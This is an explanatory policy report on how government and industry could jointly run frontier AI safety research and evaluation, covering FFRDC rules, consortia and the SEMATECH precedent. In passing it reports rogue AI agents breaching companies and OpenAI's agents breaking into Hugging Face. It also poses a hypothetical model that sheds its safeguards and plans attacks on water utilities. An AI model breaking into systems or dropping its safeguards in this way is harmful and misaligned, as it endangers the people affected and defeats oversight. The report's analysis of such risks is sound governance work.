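# Hybrid public-private institutions for joint AI safety research, evaluation and incident response

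## What a shared government and industry institution is, and how to judge one

In a hybrid institution, government and private parties share funding, control or authority. The United States has hundreds of them, including nuclear weapons laboratories, mortgage financiers and a foundation that raises money for national parks. Some researchers and officials now want one for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build these models and are known as frontier developers. The institution would do one or more of three jobs: research how to make the models safe, test them for dangerous abilities, and respond when something goes wrong.

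Neither side can do this work alone. The companies have the models, most of the people who understand them, and the computing power to run experiments at full scale. At a workshop described in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, four of the eleven participants, who were six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy, remarked that government laboratories are far behind industry in computing power and, especially, in talent. Policymakers also have limited information about how developers find and manage risks in practice, as Scott Wallsten, head of the Technology Policy Institute think tank, notes in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (2026), drawing on an international scientific report.

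Governments have classified information that companies lack, such as which weapons a hostile state is trying to build and which step it is stuck on. A company tester who sees a model explain that step has no way of knowing that it matters. Governments can also compel and punish, and they can claim to act for the public. That claim matters because even if a company tests its own model perfectly, outsiders have little reason to believe the results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that outsiders are right to distrust companies that are "checking their own homework", given how that has gone in other industries. It also argues that publishing everything would not solve the problem, since many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret.

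US arrangements so far are voluntary. In August 2026, weeks after rogue AI agents had breached several companies, the White House finalized a framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). In September, six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026) describes as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

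### Four legal forms

American law has no single template for a hybrid. The Congressional Research Service, in *The Quasi Government* (2011), sorted federal hybrids into seven categories and warned that the lines between them are blurry. The usual tools for controlling an agency, such as the budget process and the general management laws, mostly do not apply to these hybrids. Four forms are realistic candidates for AI safety work.

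A federally funded research and development center, or FFRDC, is a laboratory or study center that a federal agency, called the sponsor, pays for and a private contractor runs. The sponsor usually owns or has paid for the buildings. The contractor employs the staff, which frees the center from many federal limits on pay and hiring. The contract runs for up to five years, and the sponsor can renew it after a review; one Energy Department laboratory has operated under the same contract since 1964. The sponsor can also let the contract end, or replace the contractor and keep the center. Gallo (2026), in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, counts 41 FFRDCs under 12 agencies, with over $31 billion of federal research money in fiscal year 2024. FFRDCs may see sensitive government data and suppliers' proprietary data that an ordinary contractor would not. In return, they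 must be objective, have no organizational conflicts of interest and disclose their activities fully to the sponsor.

An industry consortium belongs to its member companies, which pay dues, choose the board, and either lend staff or let the consortium hire its own. They can close it by a vote or by no longer paying dues. It becomes a hybrid in the strict sense only when a government contributes money or takes a share of control. AI already has an industry consortium, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members develop frontier models.

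A chartered corporation is created by a specific act of government, and its charter sets nearly all its other terms. Congress designed the mortgage financier Fannie Mae to be owned by private shareholders, who would elect most of its directors. The National Park Foundation is also chartered, but it relies on private gifts, and the Secretary of the Interior appoints the private citizens on its board. Neither has federal employees. Permanently dissolving such a corporation normally takes another act of Congress.

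A supervised self-regulatory organization, or SRO, is a private body that writes and enforces binding rules for an industry, subject to a government agency's approval. It is usually a nonprofit funded by fees on the industry. One example is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which sets the rules for firms that audit public companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints its five members, can remove them, and must approve its rules. The board hires outside the civil service, and at its first meeting, in 2003, the members voted themselves salaries of $452,000, which was $52,000 more than the President's. Congress created the board by statute and could abolish it the same way. For some other SROs, the supervising agency can withdraw recognition.

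The most important question about a proposed institution is probably who can close it, because that party can usually get its way without issuing an order.

The organizers of the forecasting workshop collected 35 past US innovations to see how often the US government has led technology projects, and in which form. They used a strict definition, counting a project as government-led only if the government both decided when to start and stop development and acquired the result.

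| Class of past US innovation | Share that government led |
|---|---|
| Megaprojects (above 0.1% of GDP) | 78% |
| Ambitious science and engineering projects | 63% |
| Technologies with both beneficial and harmful uses | 57% |
| General-purpose technologies | 40% |
| Past AI developments | 23% |

Each class contains a few of the 35 cases, so reclassifying one project would shift a percentage by several points. Consortia and private contracts were the most common forms of government leadership, and one participant noted that the data included no case of nationalization.

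Assuming that someone in the United States builds an AI system by 2035 that speeds up AI research tenfold, workshop participants forecast a 34% chance that a government-led project would build it, with an average 90% confidence interval of 11% to 61%. Of that 34%, they gave 14 points to a government-led consortium, 9 to a single private contractor, 4 to a government laboratory, 4 to a nationalized company and 3 to a legally compelled company.

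These categories fit the four legal forms badly. "Consortium" there means two or more laboratories that the government coordinates, which is very different from a club of companies, and a contractor-run FFRDC such as Lawrence Livermore counts as a government laboratory. Chartered corporations and SROs have no counterpart. The bigger limitation is that the projects were built to produce a technology, while a safety body would mostly be checking one. The base rate therefore gives some support to designs in which the federal government organizes and pays private talent, but it is weak evidence about which form would detect a dangerous model.

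### Three tests

The secrecy test is whether the institution can receive trade secrets and classified facts and keep them from rivals, adversaries and the public. What companies and agencies hand over is better evidence than a record without leaks, which proves little if the institution never held anything worth stealing. SecureBio, an independent organization that tests models for biological risks, asks developers for versions of unreleased models without safety filters, so that it can measure what a model could do if someone defeated its safeguards. A company that gives a tester such a version trusts the tester. Similarly, staff with security clearances are a sign that the government trusts the institution.

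Independence is the ability to reach and report findings that funders, members or political superiors dislike. The most telling sign is whether the body has ever published a finding that hurt its funder. A new body may not have had occasion to, but that explanation becomes less plausible after several years and a dozen model releases. A consortium that criticizes only non-members has not shown that it is independent of its members.

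Other signs are visible in the contracts from the start. SecureBio accepts no funding that depends on results and keeps control of its public write-up. Developers may ask it to remove confidential business information but cannot have unfavorable findings removed, and it states whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions. Brundage and colleagues add disclosure of financial ties, cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and standard terms that stop a company from shopping for a friendly auditor.

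Both industry funding and government control can undermine an institution's independence. In Wallsten's view, industry-funded bodies drift toward consensus, and those housed in government are politically fragile. By his account, the US AI Safety Institute lasted less than two years before the government dismantled and repurposed it. Its successor in the Commerce Department, now called CAISSI, had staff reporting informally to a White House office by November 2026, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Wallsten proposes an irrevocable endowment, so that the funder has no further say. That protects the findings but leaves nobody with an easy way to fix the institution if it goes wrong.

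Accountability is the ability of outsiders with authority to see what the institution does, correct it and remove its leaders. The evidence for it is mostly in documents: a named official who can dismiss the head, a legislature or inspector with a right to the files, published rules, and some record of corrections made under pressure. The voluntary testing framework of August 2026 does badly on published rules because the White House had not released it, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Nobody outside could therefore check whether a given test had followed it.

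When a body is not independent and nobody with authority notices, this is usually called capture, meaning that the body has come to serve the interests of those it oversees.

### A flaw found a week before launch

A hypothetical case shows why the tests conflict. Suppose five frontier developers and a federal agency jointly fund a testing body. A week before a member company is due to release a new model, one of the body's testers finds that the model will drop its safeguards after a short series of ordinary-looking requests and then plan workable attacks on the control systems of water utilities. The tester understands how serious this is only because a classified briefing described a hostile state trying the same thing.

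The body has reason to tell almost nobody, because the series of requests can itself be used as a weapon, the launch date is a trade secret and the briefing is classified. But the company's engineers have to fix the flaw, and even they may lack the clearance to hear why it is urgent. The other four members may also have the same flaw in their own models, and warning them means exposing a competitor.

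Accountability requires telling the agency before launch, because the agency may be able to stop it and Congress will later ask who knew. But each additional person told could leak the information, and the agency's head may answer to a White House that badly wants the launch to go ahead.

The company also disagrees with the finding. Its managers say that their monitoring would catch the attack in practice, ask for two more weeks of discussion, and mention that the company's dues are up for renewal. If the company launches anyway, the only thing the body can still do on its own is publish. Publishing the details would help attackers. If it published only a warning, the public would have to trust the body without seeing the evidence, and rivals would learn that the launch is in trouble.

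The standard compromise, which Brundage and colleagues recommend, is to give the full report to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators, and a summary or redacted version to everyone else. This is sensible, but it works only if someone who reads the full report is willing to act. If the regulator is timid or under political pressure, the public has to trust the company again.

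Secrecy sometimes helps independence. SecureBio keeps a private set of test tasks that it shares with no outsider, so it can notice when a model does suspiciously well on tasks that others have seen. A week is too short to negotiate any of this, so the founding documents have to settle it. The hardest clause is the one that sets the default when the parties disagree. A default of silence lets a company block publication by stalling, while a default of publication may lead companies to stop submitting their models, which would leave the body with nothing to test.

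### What each task demands

How hard the tests bite depends on the job.

| Task | What must cross which boundary | How fast | Who must believe the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared research | Methods, model internals and failed experiments, between rival companies and to outside researchers | Months to years | Engineers at the companies that would adopt the method |
| Evaluation | The unreleased model, from company to tester; threat knowledge, from government to tester; the finding, from tester to officials and the public | Days to weeks before release, and again after major changes | People who saw none of the tests: officials, customers, insurers, the public |
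| Incident response | Logs and attack methods, from the affected company to other companies and government; intelligence about the attacker, in the other direction | Hours to days | Defenders who must act before the evidence is complete |

Some shared research requires organizations to share little with each other. The institute that Wallsten proposes, with about fourteen resident scholars and $12 million a year, would study the incentives of companies and states and would need no proprietary models or training data. Research on the internals of a frontier model is harder to share because it requires the material that rivals would most like to have. But research results are fairly easy to trust, since a skeptical engineer can often try the method.

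Outsiders usually cannot repeat an evaluation, because they have neither the model nor the questions. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian AI Safety Institute says evaluators should disclose as much as possible by default, partly so that others can replicate their work where feasible. According to UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, the Canadian position still allows evaluators to withhold details such as chemical and biological test data or methods for defeating safeguards. Skeptics would often want to see those details most.

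The companies' own case for outside testing is more guarded. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) wrote that third-party assessments may, "in appropriate contexts", help confirm safety claims and add methodological independence. It did not specify who decides which contexts are appropriate. The Federation of American Scientists goes further in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), asking for verifiable evidence instead of faith in institutions. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its model or the software around it, so a test done only at launch may soon no longer describe the system in use.

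Speed matters more than almost anything else in incident response. Different organizations often hold different parts of the facts from the first hour, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Defenders will act on a partly confirmed warning if it comes from someone they already trust, so that trust has to exist before an incident. Investigating what happened and who was at fault is slower and faces a more suspicious audience, and the people who ran the emergency response are poorly placed to do it.

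## Placing the work in a federally funded research center

FFRDCs grew out of a hiring problem much like today's. During the Second World War, the US government needed physicists and engineers but struggled to recruit them on its own terms, so contractors employed them in laboratories such as Los Alamos and Oak Ridge. The laboratories continued after the war and the form spread. Gallo puts the FFRDCs' share of federally funded research at 17% in fiscal year 2024, up from 5% in 1953. Some of these centers already hold both classified information and companies' trade secrets, so the form is an obvious candidate for an AI safety body, though its weak point is the center's relationship with the agency that funds it.

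### From notice to contract

The FFRDC rules are in Part 35 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which governs federal purchasing. They used to be section 35.017 and its subsections. In 2025 the council that maintains the FAR began rewriting the whole regulation, and in the new version, *FAR Overhaul*, they are sections 35.401 to 35.409. Schwabe's *Part 35—Research and Development Contracting*, a law firm's marked-up comparison of the two texts, shows that the FFRDC provisions became shorter, with few changes of substance.

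The new text applies only provisionally. Agencies adopted it through class deviations, which are authorized departures from the published regulation. The Department of Defense told contracting officers to use it from February 1, 2026, in *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 35*. According to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*, a formal proposed rule followed on September 18, with comments due a month later and no date for a final version. Gallo's May 2026 report still cites the old numbers, as does the Commerce Department's supplement, *1335.017-2 Establishing or changing an FFRDC*, which leaves approval of a new center to a designated official.

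An agency that wants a center must first verify that no existing source, inside or outside government, can do the work effectively. Critics would attack an AI center on this point. The Professional Services Council, a trade association of government contractors, argued in 2012 that private firms had become as good as FFRDCs at systems engineering. In 2016 the Defense Business Board, an advisory committee of business leaders, agreed that companies could supply most of the technical services that once only an FFRDC could. But the board still saw reasons to use FFRDCs, including avoiding conflicts of interest and handling competitors' confidential information. Both reasons apply especially strongly to testing rival companies' unreleased models.

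At least 90 days before it issues the contract, the agency then publishes a notice of its intention and asks for comments. It can skip the notice if a statute requires the center. It must also have staff who know enough to judge the center's work, set controls on cost, notify the White House science office, and define the mission clearly enough to separate the center's work from an ordinary contractor's. The head of the agency must approve the center.

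Next the agency chooses an operator, which can be a university, a group of universities, a nonprofit or an industrial firm. Federal law doesn't require a competition, though most sponsors now hold one. The pool of candidates is small. Three nonprofits, MITRE, RAND and the Institute for Defense Analyses, run 13 of the 41 centers on Gallo's list. When the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) sought bids to run its cancer laboratory in 2001, it received only one bid.

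The two sides then sign a sponsoring agreement. It must state the center's purpose, who owns the equipment if the relationship ends, what happens to any reserves, and whether the center may take work from anyone else. Before each renewal, which comes at least every five years, the sponsor must review whether it still needs the center, whether another source could do the job, and whether the center has remained objective and independent. The agency head makes the final decision on renewal. If the sponsor withdraws, the center closes unless another agency takes it over.

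These rules include no right to publish and no protection for a director whom the sponsor wants removed. The agreement with the sponsor may include extra terms, so founders who want either would have to add it there. Every year since 1993, Congress has barred the Defense Department from establishing new FFRDCs, so a new AI center would need a sponsor in another department unless Congress lifts the ban.

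### What the center gets and what it gives up

The center has privileged access to government staff and facilities as well as data. In return, it may not compete with private firms for federal contracts, except the contract to run an FFRDC. A missile maker can therefore show its designs to a center's engineers without helping a future rival bidder.

The ban on organizational conflicts of interest is broad. *Federal Research* (2008), a study of eight centers by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, defines such a conflict as a case in which an organization's other interests could keep it from giving impartial advice or give it an unfair competitive advantage.

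Outsiders tend to underrate how much an FFRDC depends on its sponsor. Most FFRDCs receive no direct appropriation. Program offices buy their work project by project, and Defense officials told GAO that 97% of their centers' funding came that way. A sponsor that dislikes a line of research can buy other work instead of forbidding it. Congress sometimes reduces this dependence by setting aside money for a center. For fiscal year 2008, it specified $31 million for Project Air Force, a study center that RAND runs, which was about three quarters of that center's annual funding. An AI center would be much better protected from its sponsor's preferences if it had its own line in the budget.

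The access is also narrower for AI than for weapons. The regulation covers "supplier data", and a frontier developer is a supplier only for what it sells to the government. An unreleased model hardly fits that description. A center would have to ask the developer for the model, its sponsor would have to make disclosure a condition of another contract, or Congress would have to compel disclosure. The FFRDC form does give a company a reason to agree, because the center cannot compete with it for federal business.

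Companies could pay for the tests, because the regulation allows outside customers if the sponsoring agreement does. Schwabe's comparison shows that the old text listed for-profit organizations as an example of such customers, while the new text omits them but does not forbid them. In 2008, Defense and Homeland Security officials told GAO that their centers did no outside work for private companies, and Energy officials said theirs generally worked only for federal agencies. A designer should therefore assume that taxpayers will pay for everything. That would cost taxpayers more, but it would prevent developers from using fees to pressure the testers.

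### Whose interests the operator and its staff have

RAND's history shows why the operator's other business matters. RAND began in 1946 as a project inside Douglas Aircraft, which built military planes, so rival manufacturers had good reason to distrust its advice to the Air Force. In 1948 it became a nonprofit independent of Douglas and continued its Air Force work without a break.

The ban on competing that applies to a center's operator does not extend to its parent company or sister businesses. A cloud provider or a consultancy that resells AI models could therefore set up a separate unit to bid to run an AI center while continuing its own sales. Only the conflict-of-interest rule could prevent this, and the sponsor would decide how strictly to apply it. The sponsoring agreement should exclude such bidders by name or by type.

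Individuals can have conflicts of interest too. In 2006 the Institute for Defense Analyses prepared a business case for buying the F-22 fighter under a multiyear contract. The institute's president also sat on the board of a company that made a missile launcher for the F-22's prime contractor, and stood to profit if the Air Force went ahead with the purchase. The president resigned after questions from the press and Congress. The Pentagon's inspector general then concluded that the president's seats on two subcontractors' boards had violated the institute's conflict-of-interest policy.

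The Defense Department's lawyers reviewed the policies at all its centers, found them adequate, and tightened them anyway. Since 2007 the centers have needed rules on gifts, outside activities and financial interests, and staff who can influence findings must file a financial statement every year. The new rules don't mention what worries me most about this case, which is that the old policy already prohibited the conduct and outsiders noticed the violation before the sponsor acted.

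In 2008 GAO found that Homeland Security and HHS still did not specify what their centers' conflict-of-interest rules must cover. The operator of the HHS laboratory required about 20% of its employees to report outside activities and let the rest decide when to report. Both departments agreed to revise their policies. By 2019, according to Gallo, GAO found that all five of the Defense Department's study centers had policies and practices in line with the rules. This is only partly reassuring, since the institute's written policy had also looked adequate.

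### What auditors found about oversight

Los Alamos is the usual example of a sponsor losing control. Two computer hard drives went missing there in 2000. In 2004 the laboratory closed for seven months, at a cost of $370 million, after classified data was mishandled and a laser accident partly blinded a student. In 2018 the Energy Department awarded the contract to a new partnership because of concerns about the old operator's performance, but the University of California was part of both the old and new operators.

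That outcome was typical. GAO counted 13 Energy laboratory contracts that had gone through competition by 2008. The existing contractor won two outright and was part of the winning partnership in eight more, so only three laboratories got an entirely different operator. The sponsor's strongest sanction is to replace the contractor while keeping the center, but this sanction is weaker than it looks because few other organizations can run one.

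The Energy Department has also drawn the opposite complaint, that it supervises its laboratories too closely. In 2013 three think tanks with different politics, including the Heritage Foundation and the Center for American Progress, objected that hundreds of department employees were regulating laboratory managers and second-guessing research decisions. Since 2002 the department has relied more on data that the laboratories collect about themselves. The National Academy of Public Administration warned in 2013 that the department still had to verify that the laboratories' self-monitoring systems catch problems before they occur. An AI sponsor would also have to choose between close supervision and self-reporting, and self-reporting is a poor fit for a center meant to end reliance on companies' reports about themselves.

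Other sponsors have limited information about their centers' work and performance. GAO reported in 2022 that the Pentagon office in charge of the FFRDC program did not receive yearly information on how well its centers performed. In 2024 it found that the Department of Homeland Security's review process might miss some of its centers' projects, and that the department was not fully analyzing the comments in its user surveys.

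The Defense Department normally renews its research center contracts without competition. In 2008 it planned to renew all nine contracts due in 2008 and 2010 with the same operators, although its reviews before renewal had become more thorough. In 2009 NASA's inspector general found that the agency had not assessed possible competitors before renewing the contract for its Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The Energy Department estimated in 2009 that a competition took about 18 months of staff time and cost each bidder $3 million to $5 million, and concluded that most new contractors had done no better than the old ones. For an AI center, a demanding outside review would probably achieve more than rebidding. The Defense Business Board suggested a review every seven to ten years, which is far too slow for this field.

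One sign of mission creep, the spread of a center into work beyond its original purpose, is growth in its income from customers other than its sponsor. Between fiscal years 2001 and 2005, that income rose from $114 million to $270 million at Sandia National Laboratories and from $47 million to $164 million at a MITRE center for military command systems, but it barely changed at Lawrence Berkeley. The Energy Department reviews a science laboratory's outside work in depth once it exceeds 20% of the operating budget. Congress caps the staff time that Defense centers may spend on Defense work but not on work for others, which gives a center near its cap a reason to seek other customers.

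### The proposed National AI Laboratory

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes an AI center that the Commerce Department would sponsor. The laboratory would develop ways to measure and evaluate models, look for security flaws, support technical standards, and advise on exports and export controls. The department's AI testing center, then called CAISI and now CAISSI, would oversee it.

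The smaller version of the plan is a testbed with dozens of researchers and support staff, costing a few tens of millions of dollars a year. It is modeled on the cybersecurity center that Commerce already sponsors, which spent $23.6 million in federal research money in fiscal year 2024. The larger version would resemble the Software Engineering Institute, a Defense Department center at Carnegie Mellon University that houses the CERT Coordination Center for software vulnerabilities. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the institute has roughly 700 staff and an annual budget of about $130 million. Gallo puts its federal research spending in fiscal year 2024 at $147.4 million.

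A budget of $130 million for 700 people is about $186,000 per person, which has to cover salaries, computers, offices and overhead. According to the Federation, new PhDs who join AI companies often receive twice the pay cap for most federal employees, and senior researchers five times the cap or more. The cap is a little under $200,000. A hundred new PhDs at the industry rate would therefore cost nearly $40 million a year, which is almost a third of the $130 million and well over the budget of a testbed the size of the cybersecurity center.

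So the laboratory could pay better than the civil service but could not match the companies. The Federation responds that many senior researchers in industry want the freedom to pursue basic questions and publish, and that some already accept much lower pay at universities to get it. If so, the right to publish is also the main recruiting tool, and the sponsoring agreement should guarantee it. The Federation also notes that top researchers may own shares in private companies, which complicates hiring them into government. Employing them at an FFRDC instead does not remove the problem, because an evaluator with shares in a developer has much the same conflict of interest as the institute president with a seat on the launcher company's board.

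Computing is a smaller obstacle for evaluation than for research. The Federation expects evaluation to need millions of dollars of computing a year, because testers can work on models that companies have already trained. It estimates that training a model at industry scale would cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, which neither version of the laboratory could afford.

The timetable is harder to fix with money. For the cybersecurity center, the first notice came on April 22, 2013, and MITRE won the contract on September 24, 2014, 17 months later. The Federation puts the usual range at 12 to 18 months. Suppose that Commerce published its notice in early January 2027:

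| Milestone | Date |
|---|---|
| Earliest contract the 90-day notice rule allows | April 2027 |
| Contract at the fast end of the usual range, 12 months | January 2028 |
| Contract at the cybersecurity center's pace, 17 months | June 2028 |
| Contract at the slow end, 18 months | July 2028 |
| Latest end of the first five-year term, at the 17-month pace | June 2033 |

The Federation's checklist includes three notices over 90 days, as the old rule required. The new rule requires only one notice but keeps the 90 days. Most of the 17 months went to other steps, including choosing an operator.

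After signing a contract in June 2028, the operator would still have to hire staff, obtain security clearances and negotiate access to models, so useful results before 2029 would be a good outcome. Developers will have released several generations of models by then. The money would have to come from the fiscal year 2028 budget, which the President normally sends to Congress in February 2027, so Commerce would have to choose between the two sizes within weeks of publishing its notice. A new President takes office in January 2029, about seven months after the contract, and a young center with no published work and no budget line would be easy to drop.

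Commerce could start sooner by buying work from an existing center. An outside agency may contract directly with an FFRDC if the sponsor permits it and the work fits the center's mission. The Software Engineering Institute is the natural candidate, but its mission is to serve the Defense Department. The Federation argues that no existing center covers the comprehensive evaluation of frontier models, and changing a center's basic mission requires the same steps as creating a new center. As a temporary measure for 2027 and 2028, such a contract is still better than waiting, provided it has an end date to prevent the mission creep that auditors complain about.

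### How this design fails

The most likely failure is that the center stays independent of the companies but becomes timid toward its sponsor. The Federation's plan creates this risk because Commerce promotes American AI abroad, and the laboratory would support that work while also looking for security flaws in American models. The conflict-of-interest rule covers the center but not the department that funds it. Officials could avoid bad news without suppressing any reports by ordering fewer of the studies likely to produce it. The earliest sign would be detailed published reports on Chinese models but only short summaries, or nothing, on American ones. Another sign would be a director who asks the department's permission before briefing Congress.

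The sponsor can also lose the ability to judge the work. The regulation requires the government to have enough in-house expertise, which in this plan means CAISI. But a laboratory that pays more than the civil service will recruit from CAISI first. Once the best testers have left, the department will base its reviews on the center's own data and customer satisfaction surveys. Warning signs are reviewers who have never run an evaluation and a renewal in which nobody outside the department read the technical work.

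Companies may also stop cooperating without saying so. A developer that has lost confidence in the center can keep sending models but send them late, only with safeguards switched on, or only after release. For every test, the center should therefore record which version it received and how many days before launch, and report this to Congress each year. These records would show a decline in cooperation well before any company formally withdrew.

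## Placing the work in an industry consortium

Developers have less reason to withhold their models from an institution they own, but ownership gives them the power to stop it from publishing what they dislike. Two American consortia show how that trade-off can work. SEMATECH is the better precedent for shared research. Chipmakers founded it in 1987 to recover ground they had lost to Japan, and it spent about $990 million on joint research in its first five years. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects and grades the country's nuclear plants, is the better precedent for evaluation. Electric utilities founded it in 1979, after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania.

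### Who controlled SEMATECH

Japan overtook the United States as the world's leading chip producer in 1985. In response, fourteen American companies with about 80% of US chipmaking capacity, including Intel, IBM, Motorola and Texas Instruments, formed Sematech, a joint research center in Austin, Texas. Because weapons depend on advanced chips, Congress authorized the Defense Department to pay up to $100 million a year, half of Sematech's budget.

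According to GAO's *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992), the members planned the research and oversaw it through a board and a technical committee of their own executives. The companies that supplied chipmaking equipment formed a parallel association, which held one board seat. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, attended meetings but was not a member, and Congress deliberately limited the Pentagon's ability to change the research program. DARPA had real leverage only before it paid. It doubted SEMATECH's first plan, so before releasing money in May 1988 it got SEMATECH to promise a detailed operating plan and to spend at least 20% of the budget on research done elsewhere.

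Congress also created a council to oversee the government's part in the venture. More than two years after SEMATECH's founding, GAO's *The SEMATECH Consortium's Start-up Activities* (1989) reported that the council still had no members. SEMATECH worried that the council would duplicate another committee. In practice, DARPA's staff, who understood the technology, oversaw the consortium, and GAO reviewed it every year.

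Each member paid annual dues of 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million (Irwin and Klenow, 1996, *High-tech R&D subsidies*). A company with $50 million in chip sales therefore paid 2% of them, and one with $3 billion paid 0.5%. GAO interviewed executives at ten chipmakers outside the consortium, and most said their companies were too small to afford membership. Members could leave with two years' notice.

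By law, federal, state and local governments together could supply no more than half of SEMATECH's money. GAO's *SEMATECH's Technological Progress and Proposed R&D Program* (1992) puts the members' share at $406.8 million by the end of 1991 and the governments' share at $402.2 million. The public share may have been a little higher, because some members were federal contractors and recovered part of their dues through their contracts. GAO raised this with Congress in 1991, though a later survey of members found that it was not a major problem. AI developers that sell to the government could do the same, so a founding agreement should settle whether members can recover dues through government contracts.

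In 1991, 219 of SEMATECH's 716 workers were on loan from member companies, usually for two years, and they made up nearly 60% of the technical staff. GAO interviewed 19 people who had returned to their companies, and almost all of them would have gone again. The loans mattered because the technology spread most easily from person to person, according to several executives. Once their engineers started talking, members also found that they had often been protecting similar trade secrets from one another. AI companies may well be protecting similar safety methods from one another, but they can't know until somebody compares those methods.

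### From a model factory to better suppliers

The founders planned to spend more than 80% of the budget inside SEMATECH, on a factory in Austin where members would develop advanced manufacturing methods together. The factory, a utility plant and offices cost $177 million to build. But better methods would not help much if the machines had to come from Japan, and American companies that made chipmaking machines were in trouble. GAO's *SEMATECH's Efforts to Strengthen the U.S. Semiconductor Industry* (1990) reported that by 1989 Japanese firms held four of the top five places among equipment suppliers. SEMATECH's own 1989 study found that its members expected to buy less than 40% of the equipment for their advanced factories from American suppliers.

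SEMATECH therefore changed its purpose. Its spending on projects with equipment makers rose from under $30 million to about $130 million in two years, and it ended up using only about 60% of its own factory's capacity. Its biggest effort was in lithography machines, which transfer circuit patterns onto chips. It spent $145 million on them over five years, mainly with two suppliers. At first, a supplier that took the money could sell the resulting machine only to members for a year. Suppliers needed customers worldwide to survive, so in 1991 the members settled for the right to order and receive new machines first.

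Some members had joined SEMATECH for the factory. LSI Logic and Micron announced in January 1992 that they would leave, and Harris followed a year later. They complained that SEMATECH had strayed into handing out cash to equipment makers. GAO said the founders should have studied the suppliers before building the factory, and that they might then have built a cheaper one. SEMATECH answered that a consortium needs the flexibility to change course. That is true, but DARPA had already questioned the first plan in 1988, partly because so little of the money would go to outside research.

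In AI safety, the equivalent of chipmaking equipment is the tools and facilities that every developer needs but none has much reason to sell, such as test suites, monitoring software and secure places where outsiders can examine a model. Rival developers could probably agree to pay for these. Joint research on the models themselves would be closer to SEMATECH's first plan, which asked companies to get better together at the work they competed on.

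### How much credit SEMATECH deserves

Irwin and Klenow give two reasons chipmakers might pool research. The first is that companies tend to underspend on research that rivals can copy, and a consortium can commit all of them to spending more. A subsidy then makes sense, because each company would rather let the others pay. The second is that companies may have been paying separately for the same experiments, and a consortium lets them learn as much for less. Irwin and Klenow argue that companies would do this without a subsidy. Members' total research spending should rise if commitment is the main effect and fall if sharing is.

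Irwin and Klenow compared research spending as a share of sales in 71 companies between 1970 and 1993. Only six belonged to SEMATECH, because the sample covered companies whose main business was chips and so left out members like IBM. The comparison adjusted for each company's earlier spending, its age, lasting differences between companies and industry-wide changes from year to year. They estimated that membership lowered research spending as a share of sales by 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points. Taking 1.4 points as typical, they estimated that the members in their sample spent $2.2 billion on research in 1991 instead of $2.5 billion.

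Their model also allows a rough estimate of how productive the joint research was. Dues were 1% of a member's sales, so with fourteen equal members and matching federal money, SEMATECH's budget would equal 28% of one member's sales. If a member's total research spending, including dues, fell by 1.4% of sales, it must have cut its own research by 2.4% of sales. Each SEMATECH dollar therefore replaced about 9 cents of research at each member (2.4 divided by 28), or $1.20 across all fourteen. On these figures, a joint dollar was only slightly more productive than a dollar that companies spent separately. Members still saved $2.40 on their own research for each dollar of dues, because the government supplied half of SEMATECH's budget.

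This result is fragile. In *SEMATECH Revisited*, Flamm and Wang (2003) obtained some of the original data and could not reproduce many of the published numbers. The original article had swapped two sets of results, and an effect it reported as a cut of about one percentage point came out as a hundredth of a point. Twelve of the original 71 companies were not directly involved in making semiconductors. Flamm and Wang added 46 companies and five more years, but the margins of error stayed very large. They concluded that SEMATECH probably reduced its members' research spending somewhat, but that this cannot settle whether the subsidy was justified.

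They argue in part that sharing research can raise research spending. Suppose two companies each have to finish the same three preliminary projects before starting a profitable project of their own, and the preliminary work costs too much to be worthwhile for either alone. If they split that cost, both may go ahead. The calculation above assumes instead that joint research only replaces research the companies would have done anyway, and there is no evidence that it did.

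Link, Teece and Finan (1996), in *Estimating the Benefits from Collaboration*, tried to measure the return directly. According to Flamm and Wang, they asked members what a sample of projects finished by April 1993 had been worth and calculated a rate of return for the companies. The companies had never tracked these benefits systematically, so the answers were partly guesses, and if a company declined to guess, its benefit was counted as zero. Link and his co-authors therefore thought their figures were probably too low. The estimates could also be too high, because the people who estimate a project's value are often the people who defended its cost to their bosses. The study did not try to measure benefits to anyone outside the consortium.

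In 1992, GAO asked the members a simpler question. Six companies said they were at least breaking even, two others said they had first done so in 1991, and Harris and LSI Logic were disappointed. Three gave no overall answer, and Micron did not reply.

Some people have credited SEMATECH with the American chip industry's recovery during these years. Irwin and Klenow doubt it, because around the same time the dollar fell sharply, a trade agreement with Japan weakened foreign competition, and the market shifted from memory chips toward microprocessors. Chipmakers' profits also began to recover in 1988, when SEMATECH was still building its factory. AT&T, itself a member, warned GAO that American companies usually held their market share in recessions and lost it in recoveries. However, VLSI Research, a firm that tracked the industry, credited SEMATECH with helping to narrow a quality gap with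 Japan. In 1986, 75% of Japanese chips and 60% of American chips passed a key electrical test, and in 1991 the figures were 93% and 84%. GAO concluded that SEMATECH's share of the credit for the improved market position was "not clear".

The best evidence is probably what the members did once the subsidy ended. In 1992, ten of the twelve remaining members told GAO that they would not pay more if federal support fell. Federal funding stopped in fiscal year 1996, and according to Flamm and Wang the members then contributed more than before. They evidently found SEMATECH worth the money. A government should therefore be somewhat skeptical when companies say that a consortium can't survive without public funding.

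### How INPO puts pressure on its members

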